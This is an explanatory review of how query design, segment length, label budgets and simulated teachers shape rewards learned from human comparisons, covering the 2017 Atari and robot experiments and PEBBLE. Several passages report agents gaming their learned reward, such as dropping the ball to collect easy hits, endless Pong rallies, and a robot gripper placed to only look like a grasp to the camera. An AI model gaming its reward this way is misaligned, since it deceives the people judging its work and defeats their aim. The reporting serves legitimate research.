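# How query and feedback design affects rewards learned from human preferences

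## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and which choices shape it

Preference-based reinforcement learning is used to train a software agent when nobody can write its goal as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts step by step in an environment (a simulated robot moves its joints, a program plays a video game), and after each step the environment returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. This works well when someone can supply the reward function, which calculates that number, but it is hard to see what the function would be for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. People can still tell which of two attempts looks better, and preference-based methods learn a reward function from these judgements.

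Early work on learning rewards from comparisons was limited to small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks, and most later work follows its approach. Anyone who builds such a system must choose several settings that have little to do with the task, such as the length of the compared clips and the number of comparisons to collect. Finding out how much the learned reward depends on these settings takes both experiments and mathematical analysis.

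### The training loop

The full record of one episode, every state and action from start to finish, is a trajectory. Teachers usually compare segments, which are consecutive stretches of a trajectory shown as short clips. One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy, and the system stores what happened.
2. The system draws pairs of segments from the stored behaviour.
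3. A teacher, either a person or a program standing in for one, answers a preference query about each pair. The first segment is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or the teacher cannot compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
4. The system refits the reward model, usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number, to all the answers so far.
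5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent, using the reward model's output as the reward. The agent now behaves differently, which yields new segments to ask about, and the round starts again.

Christiano and colleagues ran the agent, collected labels and refitted the reward in parallel. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, alternates between training the agent and refitting the reward. In both cases, the reward changes while the agent is still learning.

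Refitting needs a rule that connects rewards on single steps with answers about whole clips. Most of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two segments, $s^1_t$ and $a^1_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ of $\sigma^1$, and $\hat r$ is the reward model. The left-hand side is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$. Each sum runs over the steps of one segment and gives that segment's partial return. The probability depends only on the difference between the two partial returns. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo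 ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The system then chooses $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{D} \big( \mu_1 \log \hat P_1 + \mu_2 \log \hat P_2 \big)$$

$D$ is the store of answered queries. For each query, $\hat P_1$ is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, and $\hat P_2 = 1 - \hat P_1$ is the probability for the second. The weights $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ record the teacher's answer: (1, 0) if the first segment won, (0, 1) if the second did, and (½, ½) for a tie. A query adds about 0.05 to the loss if the model gave probability 0.95 to the teacher's answer, and about 3 if it gave 0.05. Confident predictions that disagree with the teacher therefore add a lot to the loss, and people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. For this reason, Christiano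 and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 whatever the rewards are.

### What a comparison leaves open

The loss does not depend on how reward is spread within a segment. Suppose the teacher prefers one three-step segment to another, and the reward model scores the losing segment's steps (0, 0, 0). If it scores the winner's steps (1, 1, 1), the partial return is 3 and the predicted probability of the teacher's choice is $e^3/(e^3+1)$, about 0.95. If it scores them (3, 0, 0), the partial return is again 3, so the probability and the loss are the same.

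The agent, however, trains on the reward for each step. Under (1, 1, 1), the first step has the same reward as the two that follow. Under (3, 0, 0), an agent that can find a way to repeat the first step gets 3 each time, compared with an average of 1 per step for going through the whole sequence, and a competent learning algorithm will discover this. Working out which steps caused a segment to win is called credit assignment, and a single comparison is not enough to do it.

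More comparisons help if they use segments that start or end at different steps. Suppose the teacher sees only the second and third steps, compared with two steps worth nothing. The first reward model gives the second and third steps a 0.88 probability of being preferred, and the other gives them 0.5, so the teacher's answers begin to distinguish the two models. Single-step segments would remove the ambiguity, but the teacher would have to judge a single still moment.

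*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out what unlimited answers could reveal about a reward if the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If the teacher compares fragments of every length, including single steps and even empty fragments, the answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. If the teacher compares only whole trajectories, one large ambiguity remains, called potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a number to each state (the same number to every starting state), then adds to each step's reward the number of the state it enters and subtracts the number of the state it leaves. Without the usual discounting of later rewards, the numbers 0, 2, 1 and 0 for the four successive states of the example turn (1, 1, 1) into (3, 0, 0).

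Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, because whatever it adds to the reward for entering a state, it subtracts on leaving. A learned reward can therefore give credit at odd points and still be harmless. It becomes harmful if, for example, the model gives 3 for the first step and subtracts nothing for going back, since a policy can then repeat the step to collect more reward. A few hundred comparisons may well contain no example of going back, so they may not correct this error.

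Practical systems fall between the two cases in that analysis. Lee and colleagues, for instance, only compare segments of equal length. Adding the same constant to every step's reward then raises both partial returns equally and changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned rewards partly for this reason. The level is harmless when every episode has the same length, but where an episode can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging it. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when there is both a minimum and a maximum length, as in nearly every experiment in the field.

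### The designer's settings

Segment length determines how many steps share one answer. The query budget is the total number of queries the teacher answers during training, and so the number of answers the reward model can learn from. The system can pick pairs to ask about at random, or it can fit several reward models to the same answers and pick the pairs on which their predictions differ most, a method called ensemble disagreement. It can ask most of its questions at the start, before the agent has learned much, or save some until the agent reaches the states that matter. Answer quality depends on the teacher, but the designer can choose the teacher and how far to trust the answers, as with the 10% allowance above.

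The last setting, the loss weight $\lambda$, is less visible. Many methods add an auxiliary loss to the preference loss to push the reward model towards some further property, and minimise $L + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$. When $\lambda$ is zero the auxiliary loss has no effect, and when it is large enough the auxiliary loss outweighs the teacher's answers. One example is a penalty on large network parameters, which discourages the model from memorising the training answers. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the weight of this penalty, rather than fixing it in advance, to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

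Segment length and query budget are hard to study separately, because lengthening the segments always changes something else. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers with different priorities, reports a test with 300 queries per teacher at segment lengths of 50, 35 and 1. Each teacher views 30,000 steps at length 50 (300 pairs of 50-step segments), but only 600 at length 1. Any advantage of the 50-step segments may therefore come partly from the teacher seeing fifty times as much behaviour.

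The other way is to fix the amount of viewing. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) lets the teacher view $N$ steps in total, enough for $N/2L$ comparisons of segments of length $L$. With 30,000 steps that is still 300 comparisons at length 50, but 15,000 at length 1. Since a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, however long the clip, short segments now have a large compensating advantage that they lack when the number of queries is fixed. In a test on a simulated running robot, with lengths from 5 to 40 and six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, the best length rose with the budget. The method trains the policy directly from the answers, without a reward model, so the result applies to reward learning only by analogy.

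Neither budget is quite the same as a person's time. In their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) note that shorter clips give finer feedback but interrupt the person more often, while a choice between two long clips can take more time and thought. They suggest letting the person or the agent adjust the clip length during training. Compared with earlier work that used whole trajectories, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

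### Simulated teachers

In most experiments in this field, a program compares the segments instead of a person. It adds up the ground-truth reward (the benchmark's own reward function, which the agent never sees) over each segment and picks the one with the larger sum. The answers are instant and free, so researchers can repeat a run many times. Assmus and colleagues averaged their test of segment length over 4,000 random seeds, too many for human labellers. Knowing the true reward also lets researchers measure how much performance is lost by learning from preferences. Lee and colleagues divide the return of the preference-trained agent by the return of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means no loss.

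Such a perfect teacher is also unrealistic, and Lee and colleagues built a simulated teacher with adjustable faults. A rationality constant β multiplies the partial returns in the Bradley-Terry formula. The teacher answers at random when β is zero, and the teacher's errors disappear as β grows. A discount makes the teacher short-sighted by giving the end of a segment more weight than the beginning. The teacher can also flip an answer with a set probability, skip pairs in which neither segment is good, and declare a tie when the partial returns are close.

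These faults produce different patterns of error. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, distinguishes a stochastic teacher, who follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, from a mistaken one, who flips a fixed share of answers. With β at 1, the stochastic teacher gets a pair wrong about 47% of the time when the partial returns differ by 0.1, and about 5% of the time when they differ by 3. A mistaken teacher with a 10% error rate is wrong 10% of the time in both cases, and no reward function could explain some of those answers.

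Longer segments usually have partial returns that lie further apart, so a stochastic simulated teacher becomes more reliable as segments lengthen. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't establish whether people also become more reliable. Skalse and colleagues show that, in the limit of unlimited data, a teacher who always names the better segment conveys less information than a stochastic one. The flawless teacher reveals only the order of the partial returns, whereas the stochastic teacher's error rate also reveals how far apart they are. This hardly helps with a few hundred queries, because measuring an error rate requires asking about the same pair many times.

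Even the faulty simulated teachers are built on the same assumption as the reward model they are used to test, that teachers judge by partial return. People may judge by something else, such as regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Simulated teachers also don't get tired or need time to understand a clip.

The effect of replacing human answers with scripted ones varies by task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven robot-control datasets, using the same method with each. The average score was 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones. Scores barely changed on most tasks, and on a hopping robot they were slightly higher with human answers. On a two-legged walker, however, human answers lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8 with one dataset and from 66.3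 to 59.4 with another. (Two of the other tasks have the same scripted score and spread as each other, which looks like a copying error, so the averages are approximate.) A scripted teacher seems a fair substitute on many tasks, but the small difference in average scores obscures the larger drops on the walker.

### Three measures of success

Once the system has a reward model and an agent, there are three things to measure. The first is label accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly. The second is how close the learned reward is to the ground truth. The third is how well the agent performs, in true return or success rate. These measures do not always rise and fall together.

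*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gives the clearest evidence that they need not. Tien, He and colleagues fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons of whole trajectories, all collected before the agent started training, and gave the models all the information the true reward depends on. The tasks were moving a robot arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

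| Task | Label accuracy on unseen pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. In the feeding task, most of the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to use the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. By that measure, a spoon behind the patient's head is better than a spoon in the mouth. Both reward models were accurate for the kind of behaviour in their data but not for the behaviour that optimisation then produced. Tien and colleagues also ruled out a poorly trained agent as the cause, because in all three tasks the learned reward scored the failing agent above the one trained on the true reward. In another test, with noisy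 answers, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs produced a worse agent than one with 98.5%.

*RoboReward* (2026), which studies reward models that read robot video, reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and later agent performance in simulated tasks. It measures accuracy by the error in the predicted reward, a stricter test than whether the model picks the winner of a pair. For language models, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) find in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the share of answers ranked correctly can be only weakly related to the quality of the trained model. They prove that some errors are harmless and a few help training. A policy can stall for a long time around mediocre outputs that it already produces often, and a reward model that wrongly scores those outputs as bad pushes it past them.

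Closeness to the true reward is the hardest of the three measures to define, because many different rewards lead to the same best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training any agent and is zero when they are equivalent. In that paper's experiments, a smaller distance to the true reward went with a higher return. But the distance depends on which states it is measured over. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean ones when measured over the states in the comparison data, but farther from it when measured over the states the agents visited in training.

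There is also a theoretical objection. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC limits the loss relative to the overall size of the reward function, and on some tasks the gap is tiny compared with that size. An agent could then lose almost everything it could have gained, even with an EPIC distance close to zero.

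Most experiments report the agent's true return. This is the outcome people care about, but it depends on the learning algorithm and the environment as well as the reward model. A good return in one environment therefore does not show that the learned reward is correct, and blaming the reward for a poor return requires a check like the one Tien and colleagues made.

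## The 2017 Atari and robot experiments: clip length, number of labels and timing of queries

Christiano and colleagues ran the first broad set of ablations for these systems, which are experiments that remove or change one component and keep the rest. The ablations covered clip length, the choice of pairs and the timing of queries. Separate runs varied the number of labels (answered queries).

### Tasks, labellers and schedules

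The researchers used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a hopping robot move to the right, and seven Atari video games. To hide the goal from the agent, they blacked out the game score and kept episodes running after a robot fell over, since ending them would have revealed that falling matters. They also dropped the penalty for large torques from the robots' true reward because torque isn't visible in a video.

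Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The labellers were mostly contractors, who took 3 to 5 seconds on an average query and 30 minutes to 5 hours on a whole experiment. Their instructions asked them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. These instructions push people towards judging by partial return, which matches the assumption behind the reward model.

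The teacher answered many queries early and fewer later. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels compared clips of an untrained agent. The labelling rate then fell, reaching half its initial value after 2 million frames. On Atari, the first 500 labels came from clips of an untrained agent, and the rate took 5 million frames to halve. The early labels give the agent a usable reward from the start, and the later ones correct that reward as the agent reaches new situations. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500 labels it no longer used the earliest 2,500.

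### How many labels the agents needed

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher, averaging each learning curve over five runs. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward.

That last result is odd, because the simulated teacher's answers are based only on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the learned reward being better shaped: it is positive for whatever usually comes before high reward, so the agent is rewarded sooner. One of the paper's conference reviewers found this unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another possibility is that the agents that learned from preferences explored better because they received a bonus for varied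 behaviour, which the researchers had adjusted to cope with a changing reward.

Atari was harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, the agents matched or came close to the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they eventually came near it but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it. (The paper's text gives the simulated label counts for Atari as 350, 700 and 1,400, apparently a slip carried over from the robot tasks.)

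*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by an overlapping team, compares the 2017 scores with its own. The comparison shows how much these numbers depend on the learning algorithm. The 2017 agents used A2C, which adjusts the policy directly, while the 2018 agents used a version of DQN, which estimates the long-run value of each action.

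| Game | A2C, 3,300 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

On Q\*bert, extra labels more than doubled the A2C score, while the DQN score fell when the labels doubled. On Enduro, a driving game, the A2C agent scored nothing with either budget. It hardly ever passed another car by chance, so its clips gave the teacher little to reward, and more labels cannot fix that. The two systems also differ in other ways (the 2018 one has no ensemble, for instance), so the learning algorithm may not account for all of the gap. Still, "700 labels" or "5,500 labels" is not a fixed requirement of a task.

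### Human labels against simulated ones

The human experiments used 700 labels on each robot task and 5,500 on each game, with a single run each. On the robot tasks, human labels were at least half as efficient as simulated ones, and at best equally efficient. On most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling errors, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours may explain the difference.

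One exception was Ant, a walking robot, where human labels did significantly better than simulated ones. The instructions told people to prefer whichever robot was standing upright and to use speed only to break ties. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was evidently less useful. The human and simulated labels therefore reflected different criteria, and much of the improvement came from the instructions. Enduro was another exception. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent feedback missing from the game score, and it beat the agent trained on the true reward.

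In Q\*bert, by contrast, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its tiles, and the 2017 paper suggests that the agent failed because short clips of this game can be confusing. Ibarz and colleagues later used clips of the same length and found some support for this explanation. Over 25 steps, a reward learned from human labels missed fine distinctions that a reward learned from simulated labels captured, such as whether the agent had changed one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, both rewards followed the true score well. However, the agent in this later study had started by imitating an expert, so the labellers saw competent play. Confusing clips may have been a bigger problem in 2017, when the agent began with random moves.

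Random labelling errors seem to matter less than consistent misjudgements. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their labellers made errors 5% to 10% of the time, and found that simulated errors at this rate did little harm in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where reward is rare. In Pong and Breakout, people prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, and the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit on the restart. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the original work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick lines in the scene to help people judge depth. Allowing for a 10% chance of a random answer does not correct errors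 like these, because every labeller who sees the clip is likely to make the same one.

### Choosing pairs, averaging models and fitting scores

All the ablations used simulated labels, 700 on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari. Each robot curve is based on five runs and each Atari curve on three.

Two of the ablations concern ensemble disagreement. The full system fits three reward models, each to a different resampling of the labels, then draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and queries those on which the models disagree most. One ablation keeps the three models but picks pairs at random. The other uses a single model and also picks pairs at random, since one model gives no disagreement to measure. The benefit of averaging several models is therefore the difference between these two ablations, because the single model and the full system also differ in how they pick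 queries.

Christiano and colleagues report that choosing pairs by the ensemble's disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They call this method a crude approximation to the ideal, which is to choose pairs by the expected value of the information in each answer. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice and dropped the ensemble, which also slowed updates to the reward model. Matthew Rahtz's independent reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, switched to random choice after it seemed to succeed more often in early experiments. Rahtz wonders whether disagreement leads the system to query strange clips rather than common ones. These results don't rule out better selection methods, which later benchmarks compared more systematically.

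A third ablation removed the penalty on large network parameters and left only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The paper plots the results without discussing them. Rahtz's reproduction also lacked this penalty, made queries at a constant rate and did not allow for random answers. It still learned to play Pong from simulated labels and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human labels. These refinements are evidently not essential on easy tasks, though the reproduction does not show how much they would have helped.

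A fourth variant replaced comparisons with scores. The simulated teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. Although an exact total carries far more information than a comparison, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. A few very large totals can dominate a squared error, whereas a comparison depends only on which total is larger. On Atari, where the researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither comparisons nor scores worked consistently better. The exact totals were a best case for scores, since people found it much harder to give consistent scores than consistent comparisons.

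### When all the labels come at the start

To test timing, one ablation had the teacher answer every query before the agent began to train. The results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The Atari runs used 5,000 labels instead of 5,500, a reduction too small to explain much of the poor performance.

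The simulated teacher makes no mistakes, so the labels were correct, but they covered too little of the game. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and presumably wins few points, so its clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little about the value of scoring. A reward model fitted to these clips captures only part of the true reward. Once the agent can return every ball, an endless rally is close to the best it can do under that partial reward. If the teacher were still answering queries, it would soon compare a rally with a clip in which the agent scores, and its preference for the second would help correct the reward model.

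Ibarz and colleagues found that agents can exploit a reward model once labelling stops, even if the model received labels late in training. They froze reward models from successful runs with labels throughout and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games, the new agents exploited the frozen model and did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. Persistent exploitation of the learned reward appeared only with frozen models. This suggests that the teacher needs to keep seeing what the current agent does, and that a data set containing some skilled behaviour is not a full substitute.

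The 2017 ablation compares only two schedules, so it doesn't show how many labels to save for later, or for how long. One unplanned result suggests these details may matter. Progress on the hopping robot was irregular in the run with human labels, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

### Clips, single frames and labelling time

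The last ablation cut the segments to a single step, on the robot tasks only. The Atari reward model needs four consecutive frames as input. Performance differed greatly from that with full clips, and matching the full-clip results would have taken "significantly more comparisons", though the paper gives no number.

The labels came from a program with direct access to the true reward, so the worse results with single frames must be due to the information in the labels rather than the difficulty a person might have interpreting a still image. With 700 queries, the reward model is trained on 1,400 steps in total if the segments are single steps, and on 21,000 to 84,000 if they are 1.5-second clips. At this budget, the easier credit assignment of single steps did not make up for having so much less behaviour to learn from.

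More generally, Christiano and colleagues found longer clips "significantly more helpful *per clip*, and significantly less helpful *per frame*". For example, if a 50-frame clip improved the reward model one and a half times as much as a 25-frame clip, it would be 50% more helpful per clip and 25% less helpful per frame. Longer clips are therefore better when the number of queries is fixed, and shorter clips are better when the total number of frames people watch is fixed.

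Labellers needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, so comparing clips of a second or two was nearly as fast as comparing single frames. For longer clips, the time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers therefore tried to choose the shortest clip for which the time had become linear. Below that length, extra frames make each answer more useful and add almost no labelling time. Above it, if doubling the length doubles the time, longer clips provide less information per frame and therefore less per minute of labelling.

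The second half of this argument holds only if labelling time is proportional to clip length, which is a stricter condition than being linear in it. Suppose a labeller takes 2 seconds to get oriented, plus 1 second for each second of clip. A 1.5-second clip then takes 3.5 seconds and a 3-second clip takes 5, so the clip that is twice as long takes only 43% longer to label. If it is one and a half times as useful, it is the better choice, even though labelling time is linear in length. The paper gives no timings by clip length, so it is hard to know whether labelling time was proportional to length.

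The rule also accounts only for the labeller, but the learning method can limit clip length too. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), in which people rated single clips instead of comparing pairs, limited clips of the hopping robot to 200 steps. Clips of 50 steps were too short for people to assess, and much longer ones tend to be harder for reward learning methods to use. Two hundred steps is more than three times the longest clip in the 2017 robot experiments, though steps may not last equally long in the two studies.

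The ablation tested only two clip lengths, one step and the default, so the best length could lie anywhere between them or beyond the default. The default also varied fourfold in steps across tasks, but because the tasks themselves differed, comparing them doesn't show the effect of length. Finding the best length requires testing several lengths on the same task or modeling mathematically what each answer reveals, and later work tried both.

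### How far to trust three or five runs

Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can give different results because the network's starting parameters and the agent's exploration are partly random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment with TRPO, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their robot tasks. Ten agents were trained on a simulated running robot with only the random seed changed, then split into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Each robot curve in the ablations is also an average of five runs, so those curves could differ by chance too, although one split doesn't show how often this happens.

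The Atari curves average three runs, and an average can mislead. *Let's Play Again* (2019) trained ten A2C agents on each of five games, and the mean score on Q\*bert, about 2,425, was one of the scores that the agents obtained least often. Much of the jump on that game from 5,000 to 13,000 with extra labels could therefore be due to chance differences between runs. The same problem affects other reinforcement learning research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro (2021) found that, on one Atari benchmark, conclusions based on average scores alone differed substantially from those of a fuller statistical analysis. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that identifying the best of several algorithms can take hundreds or thousands of runs.

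This objection applies less to the large losses from single-step segments and early labels than to any ranking of the smaller changes. The results with human labels are more vulnerable to it, because the success on Ant and the failure on Q\*bert each come from one run.

Each ablation starts from the same default system, so additional runs would not show how the settings interact. For example, choosing pairs by disagreement can only draw on behaviour the agent has already produced. When every query comes at the start, all the candidates show an untrained agent, so even a good selection method has little useful choice. The method's value could be quite different if most queries came later, but the experiments never varied selection method and query timing together.

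## PEBBLE and the B-Pref benchmark: query budget, query selection and labelling errors

The agents in the 2017 experiments learned only from their latest behaviour and then discarded it. On-policy algorithms like these cope well with a changing reward but need a great deal of experience, and the teacher has to keep answering queries while the agent collects it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels mainly by changing what the agent does between queries. Most later methods in this field build on PEBBLE, so its settings have influenced many later results.

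### Exploring first and reusing old experience

Clips of an untrained agent reveal little, so a PEBBLE agent explores for 10,000 steps before the teacher answers anything. During exploration, PEBBLE gives the agent a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ among those the agent has already visited. The reward is high when few earlier states lie nearby. By the first query, the stored behaviour is varied enough for a comparison to be informative.

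The agent then learns with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores every step in a replay buffer and can learn from the same step many times. Each step is stored with the reward that the reward model predicted at the time, so after a few updates to the model the buffer would hold a mixture of old and new rewards. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, which requires extra computation but no extra labels.

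Lee and colleagues tested these components by adding them one at a time on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, using 1,400 queries. Recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly. Adding the initial exploration then sped up learning and improved the final result.

### How many queries are enough

The main experiment used three simulated robots: Quadruped, the two-legged Walker and the running Cheetah. A perfect simulated teacher answered 400, 700 or 1,400 queries for PEBBLE, and 1,400 or 2,100 for the older method, which was rebuilt with a newer on-policy algorithm called PPO. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, but the older method did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100. The paper gives the results for 400 and 700 queries only as learning curves.

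PEBBLE's advantage over the older method has several sources, since the two differ in learning algorithm, exploration and query selection. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to the older method improved it on Quadruped and Walker, so part of the gain does not depend on reusing experience.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) later ran PEBBLE with a wider range of query budgets. The table gives PEBBLE's average true return over five runs, with the number of queries in brackets.

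| Task | Smaller budget | Larger budget | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 205 (60) | 571 (150) | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 301 (60) | 499 (140) | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 167 (600) | 410 (1,000) | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 28 (5,000) | 385 (10,000) | 503 |

The return rises unevenly with the query budget. On Cheetah, the agent scored 521 with 100 queries, and the next 40 brought no visible gain. On Humanoid, it achieved almost nothing with 5,000 queries but reached about three quarters of the true-reward score with 10,000. Humanoid needs thousands of labels while Walker makes progress with dozens, possibly because Humanoid has 21 action dimensions and Walker has 6.

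Robot-arm tasks need even more labels. PEBBLE matched SAC on six of them with query budgets ranging from 2,500 for the easier tasks, such as closing a drawer, to 50,000 for sweeping a ball into a hole.

### Segment length, and behaviours taught by people

Lee and colleagues also found that longer segments worked better than single-step ones on Quadruped. The longer segments were presumably 50 steps, which the appendix gives as the standard length for these robots. If so, with 1,400 queries the teacher would judge 140,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for single-step segments. They suggest that longer segments provide more context for reward learning but, as with the 2017 test, the difference in the amount of labelled behaviour is at least as plausible an explanation.

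Later papers used different segment lengths. For the task of pressing a button with a robot arm, PEBBLE used segments of 10 steps, B-Pref used 25, and a third team working from the same code used 50. Their scores for the same number of queries are therefore not directly comparable.

In separate experiments, the researchers acted as teachers themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50, and Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. The benchmarks have no reward for these behaviours. They also used 200 queries to teach Walker to walk on both legs, because an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned top scores using only one. The researchers used far fewer than 1,400 queries for each behaviour, but they knew the method well and could see during training what the agent still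 got wrong.

### Simulated teachers with faults

PEBBLE's main results rest on perfect labels. To find out what happens without them, Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the older method with B-Pref's faulty teachers, which all use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^j_t, a^j_t)\right)}$$

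$H$ is the segment length, $r$ is the true reward, $\beta$ is the rationality constant and $\gamma$ is the teacher's discount on early steps. The perfect teacher has $\gamma = 1$ and an infinitely large $\beta$. Each of the others changes one thing:

- The noisy (stochastic) teacher has $\beta = 1$.
- The mistaken teacher flips the perfect answer with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$.
- The short-sighted teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$. In a 50-step segment, the last 10 steps then carry about 65% of the total weight.
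- The undecided teacher declares a tie if the two partial returns differ by less than a threshold $\delta$.
- The skipping teacher discards the query if both partial returns are below $\delta$.

The threshold is $\delta = 0.1 \times (H/T) \times R_{\text{avg}}$, where $H$ is the segment length, $T$ is the episode length and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average return. If the agent earns 600 per 1,000-step episode, a 50-step segment earns 30 on average and $\delta$ is 3. The undecided teacher can therefore distinguish segments with smaller differences in return when the agent performs poorly.

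Both PEBBLE and the older method did fairly well with the perfect, undecided and skipping teachers, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. B-Pref reports these results in plots, and *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for PEBBLE with most of the same teachers. Its numbers, averaged over five runs, are true returns for the first two tasks and percentage success rates for the robot-arm tasks.

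| Task | Perfect | Undecided | Skipping | Short-sighted | 10% mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Button Press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 93 |
| Hammer | 37 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 37 |

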